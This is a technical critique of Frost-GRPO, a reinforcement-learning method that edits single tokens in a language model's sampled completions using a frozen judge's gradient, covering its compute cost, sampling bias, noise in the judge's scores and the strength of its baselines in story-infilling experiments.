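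The gate keeps a change to token $v$ at position $j$ only if $\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<j})>10^{-4}$. Because the probabilities at a position sum to one, fewer than 10,000 tokens can pass, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000. Usually far fewer pass, because a few likely tokens have most of the probability.

Renard and colleagues introduced the gate to stop a single unlikely token from dominating the update. They argue that it limits the size of the log-probability in the loss. A token with a probability of $10^{-4}$ has a log-probability of −9.2, whereas one with a probability of $10^{-12}$ has a log-probability of −27.6. However, the weights change according to the gradient of the loss, which hardly differs between these two tokens. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to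 the token's own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.9999 for the first token and almost exactly 1 for the second.

The same holds deeper in the network. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of the gradient a token produces at any layer lies between two multiples of $1-p$, as long as no layer stretches or shrinks its input without limit. Unlikely tokens dominate updates only in comparison with likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a factor of 0.1, about a tenth of the factor for tokens just above or below the gate's threshold.

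Yang and colleagues also observed the effect while training a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles. When the researchers updated only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the policy's probabilities changed in nearly the same pattern as in a full update, and tokens with probabilities above 0.75 moved more than when the researchers updated only those tokens. A replacement token with a probability of 0.001 that passes the gate can disturb the rest of the policy in this way. Yang and colleagues propose multiplying each token's advantage by $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1, so that unlikely tokens count for less. This addresses Renard and colleagues' concern more directly than the gate does.

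A better argument for the gate is that reinforcing a token at $10^{-12}$ would disturb the policy as much as reinforcing one at $10^{-4}$, but the policy would still never write it. This assumes that each token has its own adjustable logit, so that one update multiplies the probability of any very unlikely token by about the same factor. The token at $10^{-4}$ needs about ten doublings to reach a probability of 0.1, while the token at $10^{-12}$ needs about 37. The gate also makes the ranking more reliable, because many of the most overestimated changes involve tokens with very low probability under the policy.

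One weakness is that the gate checks only the new token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a completion contains "New York" and the change replaces "New" with "Los". The new token may well pass, but "York" is now extremely unlikely after "Los". The saved probabilities don't reflect this because they were computed on the original text. The loss includes the log-probability of every token in the candidate, so an accepted candidate can contain tokens whose probability is far below the threshold.

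In the infilling game, the exact score gives some protection against implausible sequences, because the judge would also give "York" a low probability. When the reward depends on the completion only as context, as in reverse prompting, an implausible sequence can still score well. The policy's forward pass during the update already computes the missing probabilities, so a second check then would take almost no extra compute.

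### The cost for the judge

For a group of size $K$, GRPO needs $K$ forward passes through the judge for each prompt. Frost-GRPO needs $2K$, for the parents and the candidates, plus one backward pass over the parents. Renard and colleagues therefore compare Frost-GRPO at $K=4$ with GRPO at $K=8$, so that each method uses eight forward passes, and in a second comparison they double both group sizes. Neither comparison counts the backward pass, which they say takes little compute because most of the work is the multiplication by the embedding matrix.

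That multiplication takes only about half a percent of the computation in a forward pass, according to the earlier count for eight completions. Nearly all the computation takes place in the judge's layers, which the derivatives must pass through in reverse to reach the input embeddings. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

The backward pass still takes less compute than it would in training, because the judge's weights stay fixed. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that backpropagation normally performs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. One carries the derivative back to the layer's input, and the other computes the gradient of the layer's weights. A frozen judge needs only the first. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts operations the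 same way for LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices. Passing a gradient back through a frozen $N\times N$ matrix takes $N^2$ multiplications, the same as in the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about as much compute as one more forward pass over the parents. At equal group sizes, the judge uses three times as much compute in Frost-GRPO as in GRPO. Frost-GRPO with $K=4$ uses the equivalent of 12 forward passes of the judge, 50% more than the 8 that GRPO uses with $K=8$.

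Storing the judge's intermediate results for the backward pass also takes memory. The textbook's rule of thumb counts about 20 stored vectors per layer and token, at two bytes per number. By that rule, four parents need about 2.6 gigabytes, which is small compared with the roughly 30 gigabytes for the judge's weights. Eight completions of 8,000 tokens each would need over 500 gigabytes if the software processed them together. The software would have to use smaller batches or discard intermediate results and recompute them. Recomputing them can require up to one extra forward pass.

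### The cost of the whole step

The judge's passes are only part of a training step, and a group of four saves work in the other parts. Renard and colleagues use the same 14-billion-weight model as policy, judge and reference for the drift penalty, so one can measure all the work in a single unit, one token passing once through the model, forwards or backwards. In the infilling task, the instructions, the beginning and the ending together come to about 150 tokens, and the judge reads 80 tokens for each completion. For each completion, the update needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and a forward pass through the reference model.

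| Work per prompt | GRPO, $K=8$ | Frost-GRPO, $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reads the prompt | 150 | 150 |
| Policy writes the completions | 64 | 32 |
| Judge, forward | 640 | 640 |
| Judge, backward | 0 | 320 |
| Update, including the reference model | 3,792 | 1,896 |
| Total | 4,646 | 3,038 |

By this rough count, which leaves out the policy's LoRA matrices, a Frost-GRPO step takes about a third less computation than the GRPO step that Renard and colleagues compare it with. Updating on four completions instead of eight saves much more computation than the judge's backward pass adds. But the table assumes that the software processes the prompt again for every completion during the update. If it processed the prompt once per group, the totals would be 1,496 for GRPO and 1,688 for Frost-GRPO, so Frost-GRPO would take about 13% more computation. In either case, the judge's backward pass adds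 too little computation to make the comparison seriously unfair to GRPO.

Running time depends on more than the number of multiplications. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* that a model generates tokens one after another, and that reading the weights from memory limits the speed. A scorer can process all the tokens of a finished completion in parallel. In the training runs they analysed, generation took 70 to 80% of the time, while reward models took a negligible share. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that generation took 49% of the time for a workload with fairly short answers and 58% for one with longer reasoning. They also cite other measurements from about 70% to over 90%.

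If generation takes 70% of a step and half as many completions take half as long, the step becomes 35% shorter, before counting the judge's extra work. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) supports the assumption that generation time is proportional to the number of completions, but only above a certain batch size. In the infilling experiments, each step has four prompts and every completion is eight tokens long, so the policy generates 16 or 32 completions in eight short rounds. Reading the weights probably takes most of each round in either case, so halving the group would save little time. Halving it would save more with long completions, provided that changing one token among thousands still improves the reward enough to make up for the smaller group.

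Renard and colleagues did not match the two methods on running time. How much time an input gradient adds to a step depends partly on which passes the training already makes. Hu and colleagues take their gradient from the frozen reward model, which scores the completions anyway. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses a gradient to find the tokens that matter most to the final answer of a mathematical solution. This gradient passes through the policy, and the reward comes from checking the answer. There is therefore no scoring pass to reuse, and the method needs a forward pass as well as a backward one. Frost-GRPO is closer to the method of Hu and colleagues because its judge has already run forward passes on the parents, but it also has to score the candidates.

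## What does accepting only strict improvements guarantee?

Because the judge scores every candidate exactly, no place in the group can end up with a lower score than it started with, however wrong the gradient's estimates are. Let $C_k$ be the set of candidates made from parent $y_k$. The acceptance rule gives place $k$ the score

$$r_k^*=\max\Big(r_k,\ \max_{c\in C_k}R(c)\Big)\ \ge\ r_k$$

and if $C_k$ is empty, the parent stays. The estimates determine which candidates are in $C_k$, but they don't appear in the formula. The inequality therefore holds even if the estimates are random or have the wrong sign, and the group's mean and best score can't fall either. When Renard and colleagues picked changes at random, the best score in the group stayed where it was.

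A useless gradient therefore only wastes computation. If the judge rejects every candidate, Frost-GRPO with $K=4$ makes the same update as GRPO with $K=4$, but uses enough judge passes to run GRPO with $K=8$. The proof assumes a fixed, noiseless reward, so that the same text always gets the same score. It also applies only to the samples in one group, and training on better samples may not produce a better policy.

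### Training on samples the policy did not draw

As Renard and colleagues acknowledge, the update is biased because the policy did not draw the accepted candidates. This bias can be serious. Suppose, for example, that the policy answers a prompt with A, B or C, and the search replaces every A with B but finds no other improvement. The last two rows give the average push on each answer's logit over many large groups.

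| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of the group after replacement | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Push from GRPO | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.29 |
| Push from Frost-GRPO | 0 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

GRPO makes A much less likely. Frost-GRPO's group no longer contains A, so the update can't lower A's probability directly. B's reward is now slightly below the group's mean of 4.1, so the update makes B less likely. After normalisation, A becomes a little more likely and the policy's expected reward falls, although every replacement raised the sample's reward by 4 points.

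This example is extreme. If the search replaced only a third of the As, the pushes would be −0.92, +0.70 and +0.22, close to their values under GRPO. In Renard and colleagues' tests before training, the gated search improved at most about 35% of the parents, even with a budget of 128 changes for eight completions. Because the ranking favours high-scoring parents, the worst completions also tend to stay in the group as negative examples.

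The update is best described as imitating an improved sampling distribution $q$, the distribution of completions after replacement. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when REINFORCE uses samples from another distribution without correction. Samples with positive weight move the policy towards the sampling distribution. Samples with negative weight push the policy away from themselves, and this push has no natural limit because a log-probability has no lower bound. In ordinary training, the push is limited because a completion that has become improbable stops being sampled. Frost-GRPO mostly keeps this protection because it draws new parents at every step. The exception is an accepted candidate that scores higher than its parent but still below the group's mean, because the update then lowers the probability of a text that the policy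 may hardly ever write.

Le Roux and colleagues fix this by multiplying the weight of each negative sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the sampling distribution, capped at 1. Positive samples keep their full weight. In their tests with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, accuracy fell substantially under uncorrected REINFORCE as the samples became more out of date, but kept improving under their method.

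Expert iteration trains a network to imitate the results of a search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed it for the board game Hex. A network plays against itself to produce positions, a tree search finds better moves in them, and the network learns to predict those moves. The search then uses the network to decide which moves to explore. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided version, whereas doubling the unguided search's simulations gave a win rate of 56%. In Frost-GRPO, the gradient search takes the place of the tree search, and the probability gate is a crude form of guidance by the network.

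Frost-GRPO differs from expert iteration in two important ways. Tree search explores what could follow each move, while Frost-GRPO leaves the later tokens unchanged. Expert iteration only trains the network to imitate the search, while Frost-GRPO also lowers the probability of completions that score below the mean. Anthony and colleagues observe that progress in each round depends on how far the search is ahead of the network and how closely the network can copy it. For Frost-GRPO, the exact scores measure how far ahead the candidates are, but not whether the policy can learn to write them.

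Bias alone does not show that the update is a bad one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the group-mean update without assuming anything about where the completions came from. They start from the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. For any two completions, this best policy satisfies

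$$r_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}=r_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}$$

They then measure how far the policy is from satisfying this condition, as a squared error over all pairs in the group. One gradient step on that error gives the group-mean update, up to a constant factor. The condition holds for both edited and sampled completions.

The derivation doesn't guarantee that training ends at the best policy. In one example, three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data, respectively. The policy converges to the second-best answer because it is six times as common as the best one. This failure depends on the dataset being fixed, whereas Frost-GRPO's samples change with the policy.

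*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, by Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), asks when the best policy is at least a resting point of the update. Without importance weights, this requires subtracting the drift penalty from each completion's reward before computing the advantages. At the optimum, the penalised reward

$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is the same for every completion, so every advantage is zero whichever completions are in the group. This argument works one completion at a time, so it would also cover Frost-GRPO's groups. However, Renard and colleagues add the drift penalty to the loss as a separate term and compute the advantages from the raw rewards, so their update lacks this property. Moving the penalty into the reward would be a small change to the code.

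### Could importance weights remove the bias?

The standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution is to multiply each sample's contribution by an importance weight, $\pi(y)/q(y)$. Samples that are more common in the data than under the policy then count for less, and the average is again the true gradient. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* that this requires the ratio to be well defined. In the example with A, B and C, the ratio is undefined for A because the policy writes A half the time but A never appears in the final group. Weighting the remaining samples therefore can't restore A's contribution.

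Even where the ratio exists, computing $q$ is impractical because an accepted candidate could have come from any parent that differs from it in one token. We would have to determine whether the search would have selected this change for each of those parents, which also depends on the other completions in the group because all parents share one budget.

An approximate weight would work against the purpose of the search. Suppose the policy gave the old token a probability of 0.5 and the new one 0.001, and the weight is simply their ratio, 1/500. If two of eight completions are accepted candidates with this weight and the other six have a weight of 1, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is almost exactly six, so the correction in effect deletes the two candidates. Le Roux and colleagues make the same point about good samples to which the policy assigns low probability, which is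 why they leave positive samples uncorrected. Cao and colleagues also point out that the variance of the product of token ratios typically grows exponentially with the length of the completion.

In practice, the importance weights may not matter much. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with samples from older versions of the policy and found nearly identical results with and without the weights, as long as they clipped the updates. Without clipping, training collapsed. Frost-GRPO doesn't clip, but it updates on a freshly drawn group, with a very small learning rate and a drift penalty. None of the samples in Yao and colleagues' experiment were edited text, so it doesn't settle whether the weights matter for Frost-GRPO.

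### The rest of the completion was written for another token

The gate checks only the new token, so it can let through a mismatch like "Los York", where the policy wrote "York" to follow the original "New". Even if the judge penalises the mismatch, strict-improvement acceptance still admits the candidate when the change raises the likelihood of the story's ending by more than the penalty.

If the advantage is positive, training then reinforces the mistake along with the improvement, and the leftover "York" may be reinforced as strongly as the new token. Changing the first of eight tokens can leave seven that no longer fit. The mismatch also causes wrong rejections, because the judge scores the new token together with a continuation that doesn't suit it. A replacement that would have worked well if the policy had regenerated the rest of the sentence may never enter the group.

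One remedy is to reduce the push on very unlikely tokens. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which trains a policy on refined versions of its own answers, replaces a token's probability $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is about 0.1. The push on the token's log-probability is then proportional to $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$. This factor is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.001 for one with probability $10^{-4}$, so a badly fitting continuation would have almost no effect on the policy. But new tokens close to the gate's threshold would lose their push too, and the policy would learn mainly from replacements that were already fairly likely under it.

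*RePO* (2026) has the policy rephrase outside solutions in its own style before they enter the group. A rephrased solution replaces a weak completion only when the group fails often. Rephrasing reduces the mismatch throughout the text, but it could also undo the improvement, so a rephrased candidate would need a new exact score.

A more thorough solution is to write a new continuation. In *It Takes 8 Tokens* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes the first 50 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. The policy then writes two alternatives for the next eight tokens, and a weaker model writes six more. The policy completes the solution several times from each alternative, and the average result is that alternative's reward. Training applies only to the eight inserted tokens, not to the beginning or the continuation. With a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, this method reached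 64.2% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for GRPO with the same sampling budget.

They also use a very weak form of importance weighting. The formula keeps the weights between 0.55 and 1.82, however improbable the segment, so the stated cap of 2 never applies.

Frost-GRPO could likewise keep the text up to the new token, have the policy write the rest and train only on the new token. This would require extra generation, which is usually the slowest part of training. The gradient's estimate would also be less relevant, because it predicts the score for the new token followed by the old continuation. And the score would depend partly on which continuation the policy happened to write, so a comparison of single scores would partly reflect chance.

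### Selection favours lucky scores

Chance barely affects the score from a frozen judge that returns a log-probability. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that a model's outputs for the same tokens vary slightly because the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on the rest of the batch. These differences should be tiny compared with gains of several nats. But a judge that samples its reasoning or its verdict can give the same text quite different scores on different runs.

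Suppose a parent and its only candidate have the same true quality, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The candidate scores higher half the time. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the average apparent gain when the judge accepts the candidate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_p\mid\varepsilon_c>\varepsilon_p]=\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13\,\sigma$$

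This gain comes equally from the candidate's good luck and the parent's bad luck. The guarantee no longer holds for true quality, since a candidate worse by $\sigma$ still has a 24% chance of being accepted.

In ordinary GRPO, noise in the scores makes each update less accurate, but the errors average out. Accepting only strict improvements always keeps the higher of two scores, which overstates quality by $0.56\,\sigma$ on average, whichever text wins. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. If all eight candidates in the budget come from one parent and none is really better, the parent is kept only one time in nine, and the winning score is too high by about $1.49\,\sigma$. Completions with many candidates therefore get inflated advantages relative to those with none.

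The problem can be worse when the judge only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers at random. If a parent fails and its eight candidates are all wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one passes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that such random errors weaken the advantages and cause GRPO to settle at a lower success rate. They estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the update for it, which raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points. This kind of correction would not help with selection, because a pass would still count for more than a fail and the same candidates would be accepted.

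It helps to use the first scores only to choose which texts stay in the group, and then have the judge score the chosen texts again to compute the advantages. The errors in the new scores are independent of the selection, so a candidate that is only as good as its parent shows no gain on average, and a worse one tends to get a lower advantage. Parents that survived a comparison also need new scores, because their first scores were partly luck. Rescoring takes at most $K$ extra judgements per prompt.

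Averaging several scores before the comparison directly reduces wrong acceptances. With four scores for each text, the chance of accepting a candidate that is worse by $\sigma$ falls from 24% to 8%. A candidate of equal quality is still accepted half the time, but its average false gain falls from $1.13\,\sigma$ to $0.56\,\sigma$. Neither remedy works against errors that recur every time the judge scores the same text, such as a bias toward certain phrases.

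### Where single-token steps stop

A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements stops when no single change raises the score, even if changing several tokens would. One pair of bridges printed by Renard and colleagues is probably an example. For a story that begins "Once upon a time, in a village", the best bridge from the policy trained with Frost-GRPO was "there lived a curious Kiwi who loved", which scored −157.2 nats. The policy trained with GRPO produced ", there lived a curious kiwi named", which scored −151.7. Each bridge has eight tokens, and the comma at the start of the second shifts the later tokens one place to the right. Turning the first bridge into the second by replacing tokens therefore means changing all eight, and the intermediate texts are mostly nonsense.

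Frost-GRPO can still get past such points because it makes at most one change to each parent and then trains the policy. The policy samples new completions at the next step, and these can differ from the earlier ones in any number of tokens. If no single change helps any more, the method continues as plain GRPO with a group size of $K$.

Samplers for discrete data handle local optima by sometimes accepting a worse state. Grathwohl and colleagues use the same first-order estimates as Frost Training, but their goal is to draw samples from a target distribution proportional to $e^{f(x)}$. Their method draws a change at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{\tilde d/2}$, where $\tilde d$ is the estimated change in $f$. It then accepts the new state $x'$ with the probability given by the Metropolis–Hastings rule:

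$$\min\left(1,\ e^{f(x')-f(x)}\,\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, the rule accepts a state that is worse by 1 about 37% of the time, and one that is worse by 4 about 2% of the time. In the long run, the sampler visits each state in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. Poor estimates slow the sampler down but do not change that distribution, just as poor estimates in Frost-GRPO cannot lower a score.

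Frost-GRPO couldn't simply adopt this rule, because the method always takes the changes with the highest estimates. After an improvement, the change back to the parent would rarely be among its proposals. When it wasn't, the factor $q(x\mid x')$ would be zero and the rule would reject the improvement. To use the rule, the method would have to draw its candidates at random and run a second backward pass, over the candidates, to compute the reverse probabilities.

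A Metropolis–Hastings sampler's natural target would be the distribution that maximises reward minus the drift penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. With Renard and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1, and ignoring the proposal factor, it would accept a candidate that scores 1 nat worse and is equally likely under the starting model about once in 22,000 tries. Always rejecting such candidates, as strict-improvement acceptance does, therefore makes very little difference. The two rules differ more on improbable text. If a candidate scores 1 nat better but is 15 nats less likely under the starting model, perhaps because the later tokens no longer fit, Metropolis–Hastings would accept it with a probability of 0.7%. Frost-GRPO always accepts it if it is the best candidate from its parent.

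*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applies Metropolis–Hastings to language-model text without any training. At each step, the model rewrites everything from a random position onward, and the sampler accepts or rejects the whole new text. The target distribution favours text to which the model assigns high probability. Rewriting the whole continuation leaves no tokens that were generated for a different context. Since the position can be the very first one, the sampler can get from any text to any other, which is one of the conditions for reaching the target distribution. Reaching it can still take exponentially many steps in bad cases, so the method builds the text up in blocks. On several reasoning tasks, the results nearly matched or exceeded those of the same models after GRPO. However, every step requires the model to generate a new continuation, which for a whole training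 batch would take far more compute than scoring a few single-token changes.

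## Did training on the replaced samples work better?

Renard and colleagues trained with Frost-GRPO on one task, where it clearly beat GRPO on the best of eight completions but barely beat it on the average completion. None of their runs replaced completions without using the gradient, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the gradient.

### The infilling runs

The stories come from Cosmopedia, a public collection of machine-written texts. The policy receives the first 8 tokens of a story and a later passage of 64 tokens, and writes 8 tokens to connect them. The prompt gives the length of the gap as 24 tokens, so the bridge has about a third of the space that the original story used. The software ignores everything after the eighth token, so many bridges break off mid-sentence or even mid-word, such as one that ends with "lots of rain and glo".

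Qwen3-14B was both the policy and the frozen judge, and training changed only LoRA matrices. The main comparison was between Frost-GRPO with $K=4$ and GRPO with $K=8$, over five random seeds. Frost-GRPO had the higher best-of-8 score throughout training, but the mean rewards were close, and GRPO's was sometimes higher. Frost-GRPO's policy also kept more entropy, meaning it spread its probability over more tokens, and its scores varied more.

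For a closer look, Renard and colleagues drew eight completions for each of 30 prompts at step 8,000.

| Average over 30 prompts | Frost-GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the bridge | −21.18 | −19.89 |
| Log-probability of the ending | −161.69 | −164.11 |
| Mean reward (sum of the two) | −182.87 | −184.00 |
| Best of eight | −172.77 | −181.53 |
| Variance of the scores | 81.87 | 13.55 |
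| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Frost-GRPO beats GRPO by 8.76 nats on the best of eight completions but by only 1.13 on the mean. The remaining 87% of the best-of-eight lead comes from the wider spread of Frost-GRPO's scores. Its best completion averaged 10.1 nats above its mean, compared with 2.5 for GRPO. This spread is valuable if a developer generates eight completions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With a single completion, the expected gain is 1.13 nats over 72 tokens of bridge and ending, or less than 0.02 nats per token.

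The first two rows show where the small gain in the mean comes from. Under the judge, Frost-GRPO's bridges are 1.29 nats less predictable than GRPO's, but they make the ending 2.42 nats more likely.

Frost-GRPO had the better best-of-8 score on 25 of the 30 prompts. If the two policies were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Frost-GRPO would occur about once in 6,000 tries, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. On 19 prompts, GRPO's best completion copied the story's beginning. Most of these are probably among the 19 prompts where all eight of GRPO's scores were equal.

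Frost-GRPO won on 10 of the 11 prompts where GRPO's best completion was not a copy, so it must have won on 15 of the 19 where GRPO's best was a copy. On the other four, a copy of the beginning scored at least as high as the best of Frost-GRPO's eight bridges. Copying is bad storytelling, but it can score well under this reward, perhaps because the judge predicts that repeated text will continue and the copy doesn't lead the story in a wrong direction.

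### What the two policies wrote

Renard and colleagues print all eight completions from each policy for four stories. The averages below are computed from the printed scores.

| Beginning of the story | Frost-GRPO, best | GRPO, best | Frost-GRPO, average | GRPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I live in Astoria, Oregon," | −174.1 | −199.0 | −186.5 | −199.0 |
| "Once upon a time, in a small" | −157.3 | −172.4 | −177.5 | −177.5 |
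| "One sunny day, Sally the Slug and" | −158.5 | −164.9 | −165.9 | −169.1 |
| "Once upon a time, in a village" | −157.2 | −151.7 | −163.7 | −152.7 |

The second story is the clearest case of a lead that comes from the spread. Its ending starts "They were not ordinary plants", and the best bridges were

- Frost-GRPO: "village, there lived three very special plants" (−157.3)
- GRPO: "village, there lived three magical sunflowers" (−172.4)

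The two policies have the same average, and Frost-GRPO's whole lead of 15 nats comes from one completion out of eight. Its second-best bridge, at −173.7, is worse than GRPO's best. GRPO came close to Frost-GRPO's best bridge, writing "village, there lived three special plants," several times, but that version lacks the word "very" and ends with a comma, and it scores almost 20 nats lower. With only eight tokens, the score depends a great deal on whether the bridge happens to stop at a point from which the ending can continue.

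In the Astoria story, GRPO only copied the beginning. Frost-GRPO's best bridge was "a small town with a lot of rain", which runs smoothly into the ending's "and gloomy weather". Its other bridges were about trees, the coast and the Pacific Northwest.

GRPO scored higher on the fourth story, about a kiwi. Neither GRPO's "a curious kiwi named" nor Frost-GRPO's "a curious Kiwi who loved" fits the ending, which starts "and learning new things every day!", although a reader might find the second a little closer. Seven of GRPO's eight completions were the same bridge, which put its average score 11 nats ahead. A policy that has lost its variety can still do well if the text it repeats happens to get a high score.

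Renard and colleagues describe the copying as a phase in which GRPO gets stuck in a local optimum, repeating the beginning, before it learns to write bridges that also suit the ending. They say Frost-GRPO avoids this phase and improves faster. At step 8,000, however, GRPO was still copying on most of the 30 prompts, so part of Frost-GRPO's lead could shrink with longer training. When all the completions for a prompt are the same, only the drift penalty and updates on other prompts can move the policy out of the phase, and neither is likely to do so quickly.

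### Other lengths and group sizes

Renard and colleagues repeated the comparison with bridges of 4 and 12 tokens. At each length, they also tested both methods with doubled group sizes, $K=8$ for Frost-GRPO and $K=16$ for GRPO. Frost-GRPO kept its advantage in all of these settings, so the result is unlikely to be specific to eight-token bridges. But the range of lengths is narrow. One changed token is a quarter of the shortest bridge and a twelfth of the longest, whereas it would be a thousandth of an ordinary piece of mathematical reasoning.

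Doubling the group did little for either method. Renard and colleagues describe the benefit of Frost Training as an "effective doubling" of the group using one backward pass, but their own curves don't fit this description well. If GRPO gains little from 16 completions instead of 8, a method worth only a doubling should also gain little, yet Frost-GRPO gained a lot on the best of eight. Frost Training seems to provide something that more samples from the same policy don't, which makes sense if those samples are mostly copies of each other.

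Larger groups also bring small gains outside infilling. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) reports GRPO runs at several group sizes with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Going from 8 to 16 completions raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.78 points in one setting and 0.95 in another. Going to 32 raised it by 3.11 and 1.23. Beating a GRPO run with twice the group size is therefore not a demanding test, although it is a fair one in terms of compute.

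### Is it the gradient or the replacement?

Frost-GRPO changes GRPO by replacing completions and by using the gradient to find the replacements. Separating the effects of these two changes would require a training run that replaces completions without using the gradient, which Renard and colleagues did not do. They compared the gradient with other ways of choosing tokens only before training, on a fixed policy, where the gradient led to the largest improvements in the best score. The gradient plausibly matters in training too, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from each change.

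Two such runs would be easy to set up. In the first, the candidates would be the policy's own most likely tokens at each position, with the same budget and acceptance rule. This would avoid the backward pass. In the second, the policy would generate eight completions, the software would pair them at random, and the better one of each pair would go into a group of four. This also takes eight forward passes of the judge. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing the better of each pair raises the group's mean by about $0.56\,\sigma$, or 5 nats at the spread that Frost-GRPO's policy had at step 8,000. It would not help a policy that had already collapsed, because the two completions in each pair would be identical.

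Some evidence suggests that better samples can prevent collapse without a reward gradient. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 500 mathematics problems that it initially solved only about 2% of the time. One policy learned from its own attempts, as in plain GRPO. Two others learned from attempts by a model that had seen part of the solution, one with importance weights and one without. Plain GRPO was ahead for about the first 250 of 500 steps, then both of the others overtook it.

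Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, is a more informative measure. It is the counterpart of a best-of-$k$ score when answers are either right or wrong. Plain GRPO ended with a lower pass@k than the untrained model. Kim and Barke explain that its few early successes were concentrated on a few problems, and training reinforced those until the policy wrote little else. The two policies that learned from hinted attempts ended with a higher pass@k than the untrained model. The importance-weighted version's advantage over plain GRPO was statistically significant on pass@k but not on single-attempt accuracy. Frost-GRPO's results are similar, with a large gain in the best score and a small one in the mean.

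The comparison is limited because a partial solution contains far more outside information than one new token. But it means that avoiding collapse doesn't prove the gradient is responsible, since any source of good completions that the policy wouldn't have generated might have had some of the same effect.

Kim and Barke also describe a side effect that could have helped Frost-GRPO. If the changed samples make the reward's effect on the policy $\alpha$ times as strong and nothing corrects for this, the unchanged drift penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward by a factor of $\alpha$. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this. In their simulations, such a policy reached a higher raw reward by drifting further from the starting model.

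Since neither method divides the advantages by the standard deviation, a group with a wider spread of scores pushes the policy harder. At step 8,000, the typical spread within a group was about 9 nats for Frost-GRPO and under 4 for GRPO, so the same nominal penalty probably restrained GRPO's policy more. A few GRPO runs with a smaller penalty would show how much this matters.

### How strong was the baseline?

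The Frost runs used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, which is very low for LoRA. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with LoRA and GRPO, in ten combinations of prompts per step and completions per prompt, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The best rates for plain GRPO were between $2.5\times10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, or 25 to 200 times the rate in the Frost runs. The learning rate can matter more than the method. With four prompts and four completions each, GRPO reached 40.95% accuracy at a rate of $10^{-5}$ but 36.89% at twice that rate, which is worse than the untrained model.

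These numbers don't carry over directly, because the model was much smaller, the rewards were 0 or 1, and Koyluoglu trained for only 250 steps. The learning rate times the number of steps is between 0.0006 and 0.005 in those runs. For the first 8,000 steps of the Frost runs it is 0.0008, which is within this range. The low rate may therefore not have kept GRPO from learning, but it makes the claim of faster convergence hard to interpret, because Frost-GRPO needed fewer steps than GRPO at a rate where both may have been learning slowly.

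Using the same settings for both methods doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Koyluoglu tested a way to choose prompts whose completions will get different scores. When each method had its own best learning rate, the new method led GRPO by 0.64 points on average. When both used $10^{-5}$, the lead was 0.26, and when both used $2\times10^{-5}$, it was 1.31. The split between prompts and completions in each batch could even change which method did better. GRPO with random prompts did best with few prompts and many completions each, while the new method did best with many prompts and only four completions each. Frost-GRPO might also work best with different settings from GRPO. Renard and colleagues list different training settings among the things still to test.

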